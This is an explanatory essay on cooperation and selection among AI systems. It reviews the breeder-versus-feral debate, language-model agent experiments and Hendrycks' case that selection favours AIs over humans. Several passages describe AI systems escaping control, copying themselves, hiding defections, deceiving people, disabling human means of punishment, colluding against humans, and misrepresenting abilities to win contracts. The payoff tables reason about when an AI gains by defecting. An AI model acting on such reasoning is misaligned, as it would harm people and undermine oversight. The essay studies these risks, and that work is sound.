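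The strongest evidence for deliberate rules comes from Elinor Ostrom's comparison of communities that manage forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. The successful ones tended to have clear boundaries, a fair balance between what members contributed and what they received, and members who helped make the rules. Members monitored one another, began with mild penalties, and settled disputes with little effort or expense, and their governments let them organise themselves. In larger systems, such groups were nested inside wider ones. David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox argued in 2013 that these principles follow from the evolutionary theory of cooperation and suit many other kinds of group. They expected the principles to apply between groups as well as within them.

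Ostrom called a system with many decision-making centres *polycentric*. She recommended such a system for climate change, so that cities, regions and countries could act and learn from one another without waiting for a single global treaty. A polycentric system would also preserve some of the variety that Hanson thinks the world is losing.

A polycentric system cannot easily put a boundary around the resource. Ostrom's communities could often keep cheats out of the forest, but nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere. Countries can, however, restrict trade with each other. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Waring and colleagues suggest carbon tariffs and "climate clubs", groups of countries that cut emissions together and penalise outsiders. Such penalties can make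 joining worthwhile for each country. They also raise the second-order problem of costly punishment, because each member would prefer others to bear the cost of enforcement.

Zandee and colleagues cite the protection of the ozone layer as evidence that a global resource need not collapse as it did in their simulation. Unlike the simulated people, real governments could see the danger coming. The ozone layer was easier to protect than the climate, though, because relatively few firms made the harmful chemicals and substitutes became available. Agreement can produce restraint at the global level, where selection cannot, but it works best when restraint requires little sacrifice and the parties can make one another comply. Waring and colleagues hope that carefully managed competition could help to build such agreement, for example through market rules that reward companies for lower emissions.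 Someone would still have to choose those rules for the good of the whole world, because there is no selection between worlds to favour them.

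## Selection among AI systems: the debate and the experiments

The third premise of the evolutionary reply is that the conditions that favour cooperation will hold among AI systems. This assumes that AI systems undergo selection, and in a loose sense they already do. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ from one another, and so do the instructions people give them. Developers build new models from old ones and reuse instructions that worked, and customers drop systems that do badly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, conclude that language models in everyday use will evolve much as human customs do.

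Wheat and sheep also vary, inherit traits and differ in fitness, but farmers decide which of them reproduce. The danger from AI evolution would depend largely on whether people keep that kind of control.

### Breeding and going feral

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would give AI systems selfish drives, such as preserving themselves and gathering resources. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it resembles the blind process that shaped wild animals less when intelligent planners direct more of it. They compare AI development to domestication. Dog breeders could choose tame dogs, and companies can likewise keep the models that obey and drop those that don't. Even intense market competition need not produce selfish systems if customers want docile ones.

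A warning followed in April 2026 in *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. Szathmáry wrote the standard work on major evolutionary transitions with John Maynard Smith. The paper distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral.

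Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors accept in turn that catastrophe is less likely while people keep a breeder's control over AI. The two sides disagree about how secure that control is.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, presents the biologists' case against relying on human-directed selection. Farmers select animals for traits such as wool or milk, which don't help them escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people and escape. Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For example, if an operator deletes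 every unauthorised copy of a program except one copy of a variant that can hide, and that variant doubles daily, there will be more than a million copies in 20 days.

Such a variant would not need to be very intelligent, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. It could also evolve faster than any organism, because AI systems can pass on what they learn and improve themselves by design. Müller and his co-authors therefore want people to keep absolute, central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

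Their argument about escape is sound, provided escaped systems can keep copying themselves and pass on the traits that helped them. A system that evades its monitors once before someone shuts it down leaves no descendants to inherit those traits.

### The exchange between Boudry and the biologists

In a 2026 commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Boudry argued that the warning, published in the same journal, overstates how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. Developers do improve systems by varying them and keeping the best, but they choose the tests and decide what to copy. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argued more generally that whether evolving systems become selfish depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

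In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. They argue that as systems become more complex, developers have to judge them by their behaviour, and such testing can miss rare failures. The arithmetic supports this, because even if 3,000 tests turn up no failure, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand, or a thousand failures a day in a system that people use a million times a day.

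Boudry further notes in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders, too, selected by outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. But breeders often got traits they had not wanted. Flat-faced dogs struggle to breathe, and selecting hens for their individual egg production may favour aggressive ones.

The two sides disagree more deeply about deception. Müller and his co-authors think AI systems could use it to gain leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry replies that current models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive either, but moths that fool birds leave more offspring, so their genes spread. He sees no such feedback for a language model, whose future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

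Market competition may select for AI models that flatter their users or exaggerate their results. If such models sell better, their developers have a reason to build the next ones the same way. This feedback runs through customers and companies, so it works whether or not the models want anything.

The biologists also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, some without explicit prompting and some by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. A commenter on Boudry's article adds that an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These events show that systems can escape, but not that escaped systems have begun to evolve, which would require copies to persist, vary and differ in how many further copies they leave. Müller and colleagues themselves say that the self-copying is not yet a consequence of evolution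 but could make evolution possible.

They invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that governments should not wait for certainty if society could collapse. Boudry objects that precaution has its own downsides, and blames it for delaying nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But he allows that irreversible catastrophes may be an exception, and he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about theory.

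The distinction between breeder and ecosystem is hard to enforce as it stands, because a system might drift from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking each system for the parts of an evolutionary loop. An inspector would ask whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether its instructions, memories or code persist in those copies, whether these can change, whether anything rewards some versions over others, and whether the system can reach the web or rent computers. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry. This is better than arguing about whether AI is already Darwinian, since an inspector can answer each question separately.

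On the evidence so far, Boudry seems right that people still control nearly all reproduction of AI systems. Experiments can test whether that control leads to good results.

### Generosity across generations

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes. They gave ten units of a resource to each of 12 *agents*, language models that act on their own towards a goal. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents could give part of what they had to a partner, who received double the amount. No pair met twice, so a gift could benefit the donor only through reputation. Donors saw what share their partner had given in the previous round, what share the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

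After the last round, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. The researchers did five runs of ten generations for each of three models, and all the agents in a run used the same model. If every agent always gave everything it had, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

Cooperation among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents rose over the generations in three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their holdings in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs some minimum of generosity at the start for cooperation to grow, much as tit-for-tat needs enough other tit-for-tat players. Cooperation declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and rose in several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash before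 falling sharply.

The models also used punishment differently. In a second version of the experiment, donors could spend units to remove twice as many from a partner. Claude agents punished in fewer than one encounter in a thousand and ended up somewhat richer than they did without the option. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

It is tempting to read the Claude result as selection favouring generosity, but the average could also have risen because new agents wrote more generous strategies than the ones they read. Suppose agents give 50 per cent on average, the survivors give 51, and the newcomers read the survivors' advice and decide to give 55. The next generation averages 53 per cent. Only one of those three points comes from selection, and the other two come from rewriting. (In the Price equation, applied to agents instead of groups, these are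 the covariance and the change in transmission.)

Selection and a bias in the rewriting may both have affected how generous the agents became. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, and newcomers were often more generous than survivors. In the best GPT-4o run, selection favoured them in only two, and newcomers were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say they cannot rule out such a bias.

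Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Why Are We Moral?* by having children always inherit their parent's moral type. Their agents live as prehistoric foragers who can gather plants, hunt, share food, rob and fight. Instructions make each agent selfish, devoted to its kin, kind to those who reciprocate, or kind to everyone. Across 20 runs, the types that were kind beyond their own families survived most reliably, and selfish agents did badly.

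Part of that result follows from the rules of the simulated world. Hunting works better in groups, and newborns usually need food from their parents, which selfish agents by definition don't give. The simulation shows that cooperative agents can do well where survival requires cooperation, but not that most AI systems will face such conditions.

### Teams, group size and shared rules

Simulations by Efferson and colleagues suggested that repeated interactions and group competition sustain cooperation better together than separately. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) looked for the same effect in two teams of three agents. Each player in a pair received 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and the other received nothing. The agents played for many rounds and could leave a partner.

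With repeated dealings alone, each agent met all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. With group competition alone, agents met only the other team and tried to get the highest team score. In the combined condition, they met everyone and pursued both goals. The model Phi4 cooperated in 21 per cent of rounds with repeated dealings alone, 13 per cent with group competition alone and 43 per cent in the combined condition. For Qwen3, the figures were 22, 23 and 32 per cent. The third model, Cogito, cooperated most under group competition alone (59 per cent, against 55 in the combined condition), but it also understood the game least well.

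The extra cooperation went mainly to teammates, as it did among Efferson and colleagues' players in Papua New Guinea. But nothing evolved in this experiment, and the instructions may explain most of the result. A game with a teammate is no longer a dilemma for an agent that wants its team to score highly, because cooperating raises their joint score from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects. Under group competition alone, agents never met a teammate they could help.

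First moves are more informative, because agents made them without knowing who their partner was. Phi4 cooperated on 43 per cent of first moves in the combined condition and 29 per cent in each of the other conditions, but the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and two of every five partners were teammates.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included selection in a simulated population of 512 people who use AI assistants. Each person chooses one of three models and tells it to be either collective or selfish. The models had written the assistants' strategies in advance as 9,216 short computer programs. After playing in random groups, people compare results with someone else and tend to copy the model and attitude that earned more. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations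 in each run.

The experiments used three games. In the public goods game, the group shares double whatever its members contribute. In the disaster game, everyone benefits if at least half contribute. In the resource game, heavy harvesting depletes a common stock. Welfare in the table runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the best.

| | Public goods | Disaster | Resource |
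|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective users, groups of 4** | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Collective users, groups of 64** | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| **Welfare, groups of 4** | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **Welfare, groups of 64** | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over and most of the possible gains disappeared. Small groups did much better, which Willis and colleagues attribute to group selection. If half of the population is collective, one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective users, while a random group of 64 almost never does.

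Random grouping doesn't help altruists who give unconditionally, so it can't be the whole explanation. A contributor to the public good gets back half of the contribution in a group of four and a thirty-second in a group of 64, so contributing is a loss in both, though a smaller one in the group of four. Many of the collective programs, however, kept contributing only if others had done so in the previous round. Gemini's typical program required all three of the others to contribute. Such programs sustain cooperation when the others contribute and stop losing when they don't, so here too group selection seems to depend on reciprocity.

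Selection also favoured the collective attitude less than the table may suggest. Random changes alone would leave each attitude at about half. The collective share ended slightly above half only in the resource game with groups of four. In the other cases selection worked against collective users, though more weakly in small groups.

The simulated assistants could not talk, identify one another or agree on a rule. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave agents more of these abilities. The agents shared a stock of fish and had to discover how their catches affected it. They could punish one another, see how well others were doing, and vote each round on a common rule. A run ended when the stock collapsed or an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

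The researchers then removed some of these features for three of the models. Without voting or information about others' success, societies lasted 16 rounds on average. They lasted only 18 when agents could see others' success and imitate whoever was doing best, but 27 when agents could vote and not imitate. Societies of agents who started out selfish averaged 38 rounds with voting alone. Imitation can make matters worse when the most successful agent is overfishing.

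Voting didn't help every model. GPT-4o societies with only voting lasted about 17 rounds. Where fish were plentiful, some initially altruistic societies of smaller models caught too little and starved. Still, a shared rule generally increased cooperation more than copying success did, which fits the human evidence that agreement can produce restraint where selection fails to.

### Programs that overwrite one another

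Language models learn from human writing, so they may cooperate in a game because their training text describes it. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, removed that influence by starting with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. In every cycle, each program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another. The two run in a shared memory where each can write over the other. Every instruction uses one unit of energy, and the program with more energy runs faster.

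The system doesn't copy programs automatically, so a program reproduces only if it happens to evolve code that writes itself over its partner. It can also take energy from its partner, but a fifth of that energy is lost.

Self-copying programs evolved, and stealing stayed rare even though partners met at random and remembered nothing. This seems to conflict with the rule that altruism needs assortment. A simpler model by Jha and colleagues suggests that the answer depends on timing. In one version, two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. If reproduction depends on the players' energy after the encounter, defectors take over. If the winner copies itself over its partner before they interact, cooperators take over, because the overwriting creates perfect assortment, with every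 player dealing with a copy of itself.

Cooperators also take over if reproduction depends on the energy players had before the encounter, because the gains from defecting then come too late to affect who reproduces. Cooperation still won in this version when the researchers let the timing evolve.

When the researchers varied the efficiency of theft from 25 to 95 per cent, the average share of defectors stayed between 17 and 21 per cent. But when some places received much more energy than others, populations with random partners collapsed into simple, low-energy programs, while populations whose programs met only their neighbours kept their energy and evolved more complex code.

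"Cooperation" here means only that a program doesn't steal while reproducing. The program still reproduces by erasing its partner's code, and the energy it leaves behind is then available to its own copy. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are not harmless and that many systems restrict access to an agent's internal state.

### A market for arithmetic

The experiment that isolates selection most clearly involves no cooperation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, for example (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

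Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, errors carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every *token* (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

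Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rules. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback on their results, so they could not plan for the market.

At first, agents would have gone broke quickly in either market. They answered 37 per cent of problems correctly, so they lost an average of 215 units a round in the market that fined errors. They needed to answer 80 per cent correctly to break even there. In the market that charged for tokens, they wrote about 309 tokens a round and lost 209 units. To break even, they had to write 100 or fewer.

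Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control with no payments. Each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, first round** | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| **Accuracy, last round** | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| **Tokens, first round** | 312 | 309 | 310 |
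| **Tokens, last round** | 443 | 160 | 383 |

The market that fined errors produced prompts with phrases such as "Double-check your calculations". The market that charged for tokens produced "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". This model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Across all 1,751 prompts, the correlation between accuracy and number of tokens was 0.82.

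Selection was also stronger where tokens cost money. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral control.

The first column of the table needs care because accuracy in the neutral control rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although accurate agents had no advantage there. With only ten runs, this could be chance, or the model may tend to add advice about careful work whenever it rewrites a prompt. Only 27 points of the 57-point rise where errors were costly therefore count as evidence of selection, because only those are above the neutral control. The increase in tokens in that market might not be due to selection. The fall in accuracy where tokens cost money is much clearer evidence, because accuracy rose in the control but fell in this market, ending 57 points below the control.

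Vallinder and Hughes had no such control, but they could have added one by choosing survivors at random and letting newcomers read those agents' strategies. If generosity had still risen with Claude, the cause would have been the way the model rewrites strategies. Their agents also knew the rules and that the richest would survive, so planning could have produced some of the change. The experiment still shows that cooperation can grow over generations of AI agents, but not how much of the growth was due to selection.

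Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and they admit that their markets are not realistic. Most customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result matters more for work that customers rarely check, such as a long summary of documents they haven't read. It also weakens the reassurance offered by the comparison with domestication, because people wrote the rules of this market and controlled all reproduction in it, yet still bred agents that were useless for the job.

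### What decides the direction

Conditions that favour cooperation can therefore hold among AI systems, but not automatically. Whether agents cooperate depends on what the payoff rule rewards, how they meet, and what dispositions they acquired in training.

Training sets where a population starts and which changes are likely, which can determine the result when outcomes are finely balanced, as they seem to have been in the Claude runs of the donation experiment. But a strong payoff rule can override it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to drift towards careful instructions when left alone, and a charge of one unit per token reversed that drift within 25 rounds. A developer who trains a model to be careful or kind therefore can't be sure its successors will behave the same way if customers reward something else. Pilgrim and colleagues cite another experiment in which agents bidding for contracts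 rewrote their own instructions and came to misrepresent their abilities because that won more contracts.

The way agents meet is easier to overlook. A company that moves its assistants from groups of four to groups of 64 may think of this as growth, but it also makes each assistant give up more by contributing and removes most of the protection that reciprocity gave. Reputations, votes and the option to leave a partner could restore some of that protection, but someone has to provide them and keep them accurate.

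Most of the language-model experiments that included selection applied it only to instructions or strategies. In the study by Willis and colleagues, simulated users could also switch models, but only among three existing ones. None of these experiments trained new models, so each model kept whatever good habits its training had given it. Companies do train new models, so selection can act on those habits too.

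As long as people, like breeders, choose which AI systems are copied, they can correct a bad payoff rule once they notice its effects. If systems reproduce on their own, nobody sets that rule. Traits that lead to more copies spread, and accuracy or honesty towards people would last only as long as it helped a system obtain the computers it runs on.

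## Whether cooperation among AI systems would include humans

AI systems could cooperate reliably with one another without cooperating with people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reviews the main theories of cooperation and argues that most of the mechanisms they describe would lead AI systems to cooperate with each other but not with humans. He assumes that natural selection will shape AI systems, which Boudry and others dispute. But much of his argument also applies to systems that plan ahead and pursue their own goals, whether or not selection shaped them.

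### When human help loses its value

Hendrycks expects reciprocity to last only while humans can benefit AI systems. He points out that people cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to give in return.

The repeated game shows when cooperation would stop. Suppose that helping a human costs an AI system 1 per round and that the human's help is worth v to it. The chance of another round, w, is 0.95, so a partnership lasts 20 rounds on average. The human stops helping once the AI system defects. A system that always cooperates then earns 20(v − 1), while one that always defects earns v once. Cooperating pays if

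20(v − 1) > v, which simplifies to v > 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

| Value of human help (v) | AI system cooperates | AI system defects |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 40 | 3 |
| **1.5** | 10 | 1.5 |
| **1.1** | 2 | 1.1 |
| **1.05** | 1 | 1.05 |
| **0.5** | −10 | 0.5 |

A system that maximizes only its own payoff behaves equally well whether the value of human help is 3 or 1.1, but stops cooperating at 1.05. Years of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence about what it would do once human help was worth slightly less.

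Unequal power does not by itself end reciprocity. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of cleaner fish, which swim safely into predators' mouths to eat debris from their teeth. The predator could swallow the cleaner but can't clean its own teeth. Hendrycks moves quickly from the claim that AI systems will be far more capable than humans to the claim that humans will have little to offer them, but the second claim needs its own argument.

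Penalties can make up for help that is worth too little. If humans respond to each defection by withdrawing their help and imposing a loss of P, the AI system does better by cooperating when v + P exceeds about 1.05. Humans whose help is worth 0.5 need a penalty above about 0.55, and humans with nothing to offer need one above about 1.05. If they notice only half of all defections, v + P must be twice as large, about 2.1. Hendrycks expects capable systems to hide some of their defections. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that predatory people usually restrain themselves when others might punish them, but are still inclined to prey on others.

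Threats also give the AI system a reason to get rid of whoever makes them. At v = 3 it would lose by ending the partnership. At v = 0.5 it cooperates only to avoid the penalty and loses 10 over an average partnership, so it would gain by giving up anything less than 10 to disable the humans' means of punishing it. Penalties therefore work only as long as humans can protect those means.

### Copies and groups

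Hendrycks writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". This reverses Hamilton's condition, rb > c, which requires the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b) to be *less* than relatedness (r). The correct version supports his conclusion. If r is zero between an AI system and a human, kin selection cannot favour help that costs the system anything. Under his wording, it would favour such help at any cost.

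Hendrycks adds that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that humans would not want AI systems to treat them as humans treat cows. But relatedness in Hamilton's sense is different from shared DNA, because a gene that every human and every cow carries cannot become more common when humans help cows. The comparison is a fair warning about how a powerful species may treat a weaker one, but it does not apply kin selection.

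AI copies are a clearer case because, as with clones, r among them is 1 when they compete with different systems. But what counts as a copy depends on the trait. In the simulated arithmetic market, all the agents ran on the same model, but those with unrelated prompts were themselves unrelated for any trait that came from the prompt.

Copies of a model don't automatically favour one another. As long as developers decide how many copies to run, a model doesn't gain copies by favouring its own kind. Nepotism becomes a serious risk if systems can influence their own copying, for instance by recommending or building their successors.

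Hendrycks argues that a mixed group of humans and AI systems would lose to a group of AI systems alone, unless the humans add value. Suppose two firms each earn 100 from their AI systems and reinvest everything. One also employs people who add 5 and cost 8, so it has 97 to reinvest. If this makes it grow 3 per cent more slowly each year, it will be half its rival's size after 23 years. But if the people add 8 and cost 5, the mixed firm outgrows its rival. Competition between groups removes any member, human or machine, that costs more than it contributes.

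He also expects AI systems to see one another as their group and to treat people as chimpanzees treat a rival troop, but this is less certain. Among the Kenyan herders, people's willingness to cooperate followed shared norms about raiding more closely than anything else the researchers measured. An AI system that has learned from human writing and works in a hospital may share more norms with the hospital's staff than with a rival's AI, so the groups might not divide humans from AI systems. Shared norms would not save the staff's jobs, however, if employing them made the hospital lose to its competitors.

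More intelligent systems might also reason their way to better morals. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them. A system trying to maximise total pleasure might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy. When people are asked to design a just society without knowing their own place in it, they rarely consider that they might be another animal, and AI systems might leave out humans in the same way.

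### Comparative advantage

Human work can be useful to an AI system that is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the system can write 100 reports or carry out 10 repairs, while a person can manage one report or one repair. The system gives up 10 reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the system gives the person five reports in exchange for a repair, both gain. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Salib and Goldstein think it may keep humans valuable long after AI systems have surpassed them.

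The example assumes that the person is already there and owns what they live on. Suppose the land, food and energy behind that hour of human work could instead run machines that write 50 reports, while the person's repair saves the system only 10. The system still gains more by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but it gains most by taking their resources. Copying also limits what the person can earn, because nobody will pay them more for a repair than it costs to run another machine that can do it.

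Draught animals are an example of this limit. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. They could still pull ploughs, but tractors did the work for less than the animals cost to keep. Horses couldn't own land or retrain, so the comparison is too pessimistic for people who can.

In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. One of the authors replied that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something, and mentioned cost disease, the tendency of industries whose productivity barely rises, such as live music, to become more expensive as other industries improve. If only humans could provide some service, its price might rise as AI made other things cheap, but only if buyers wanted a human in particular. People often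 do, but an AI system would only if its values included that preference.

Human labour might not be worth using even if it were free. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, describes a late stage at which humans would be "worse than useless" for achieving any physical goal. In the example, this would happen if checking and redoing the person's repairs took the system longer than doing them itself. No price for the repairs could then benefit both the person and the system.

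### Machines that people still run

For now, AI systems depend on people to mine ores, make chips and run power stations, so AI systems that wiped out humanity would eventually stop running too. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes watching for the point at which an AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without humans.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when that point might arrive. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He stresses that robots break down and that their hands are much clumsier than human ones. He also points to unwritten knowledge, arguing that if everyone in the chip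 industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that companies will profit from training AI systems in these skills, and that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do. If she is right about control, rapid progress in AI would greatly shorten the wait. It would help less with Lee's problem of building millions of robots that are cheap to maintain.

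This dependence protects few people, since even 50 million are less than 1 per cent of humanity. It also doesn't guarantee their freedom. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and carry out an AI system's instructions. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before AI systems are fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra warns that once a few thousand workers were enough, AI systems might get them by coercing people or recruiting volunteers.

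The AI systems also face a social dilemma among themselves. All of them benefit from a working power grid, including any that mistreat the people who run it. Each can therefore leave it to the others to treat people well, much as a villager can leave it to the neighbours to maintain a shared ditch.

### Property, contracts and law

People can also have income without working. Someone who owns the land under a data centre can collect rent from AI systems that have no use for human labour. Collecting that rent requires courts that enforce the owner's right to it, and Salib and Goldstein argue that law could give AI systems their own reasons to want such courts.

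Salib and Goldstein begin with a model in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone. Mutual attack gives each side a payoff of 1,000, and peace gives each 3,000. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the victim with nothing. Attacking therefore yields more whatever the other side does. Giving AI systems protections, such as a right not to be deleted, might not solve this, because such rights require humans to give something up and AI systems would doubt that humans would honour them. The same doubt applies to protections for humans that require AI systems to give something up. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Trade would then consist of many small deals that benefit both sides.

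Suppose that such trade adds 200 a year to what each side gets from peace, and that it has a 95 per cent chance of continuing each year. The trade is then worth 4,000 in all, so peace brings 7,000, more than the 5,000 from an attack. At 50 a year, trade is worth only 1,000, and attacking brings more than peace. The break-even point is 100 a year. In this simple version, trade doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. An AI system that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so each side must also trust the other.

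Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of roughly human ability. Much stronger systems might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. They might still want property law among themselves, and weaker AI systems might object to the seizure of human property in case theirs was next. That is a real reason for restraint, but a legal system can serve its members well and exclude everyone else, as states have often done by protecting their citizens' property while seizing land from the peoples they colonised.

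Hendrycks recommends the opposite: governments should avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread. His advice seems better while humans can still switch systems off, because they then have less need to bargain and more to lose by giving up control. Salib and Goldstein's proposal becomes more attractive if humans are already losing that control and trade still benefits both sides. Governments would struggle to recognise that moment and pass the necessary laws in time.

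### Training, conscience and coalitions

Developers can also train AI systems to care about people, whether or not people are useful to those systems. As long as people decide which systems to copy, selection can support this training, just as breeders' choices supported tameness in dogs.

Training doesn't always instil the intended goal. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI that learned to collect apples in a game full of monsters, where shields were useful. When researchers moved it to a game without monsters, it kept collecting shields. They offer this as a warning, but the same kind of error could benefit people. A system that learned to help humans because training rewarded it might keep helping them after they were no longer useful.

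Selection could still remove a disposition to favour humans if systems with it left fewer copies and people no longer controlled copying. If such systems started as 99 per cent of the population and left 5 per cent fewer copies than the rest in each round, they would fall below half after about 90 rounds, or three months if systems copied themselves daily.

Hendrycks finds some mechanisms more promising than reciprocity or kinship. One is better incentives during training, though he warns that these can go wrong. His example is a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them for more steaks. A second mechanism is an artificial conscience, a separate part of the system that checks planned actions and blocks harmful ones. Unlike a penalty, it works even when nobody is watching. But selection would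 favour systems that found ways around it, perhaps by coming to believe that their harmful plans were safe.

A third mechanism is a coalition against would-be dominators. Boehm argued that human groups have often banded together to stop their strongest members from ruling them, and that weapons helped because they made even weak people dangerous. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could form a similar coalition, an "AI Leviathan", to restrain any system that sought too much power. The coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members colluded against humans. Weak members of human bands had a say partly because they could fight, and humans would need some comparable influence over the coalition, or it might protect only AI systems.

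To keep such a coalition tied to humans, Hendrycks considers making the spread of AI systems depend on people, for instance by designing systems that work properly only if humans are doing well. As a precedent for unequal partnership, he cites corals, where the algae living inside give the coral up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make in exchange for shelter and raw materials. He expects selection to weaken any dependence that makes AI systems less efficient, but thinks the dependence might last long enough to be useful.

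### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

A more radical proposal is that humans and AI might merge into one organism, as two microbes once did to form the complex cell. They would then share an interest in reproduction, because neither could leave descendants without the other.

In 2023, Rainey described a simple law that could start the process. It would require everyone to have an AI device, and whenever a child was born, the contents of the parents' devices would pass to the child's. Children would inherit both genes and AI, and combinations that led to more children would spread. He expects humans and AI to become so dependent on each other that the law would no longer be necessary. He thinks inheriting AI from one parent would probably work best, as with mitochondria, because versions from two parents might compete. He also worries that a state or religious group could alter what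 children inherit to serve its own ends.

The rule ties an AI's success to its user's only if the AI spreads solely through the user's children. Suppose that an AI gets half its copies that way and half through strangers who download it. If a change cuts the first half by 20 per cent and raises the second by 30 per cent, the AI ends up with 0.4 + 0.65 = 1.05 times as many copies as before, while its user's family shrinks. Current AI systems spread almost entirely through companies and downloads.

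Selection on such families would also be slow. A combination that gave people 10 per cent more children would take about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years, to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half. Rainey expects dependence to grow much faster because AI can learn from its user and respond at once. That is plausible, but the AI would then be adapting to whatever goal its designers set, which might not be the family's success.

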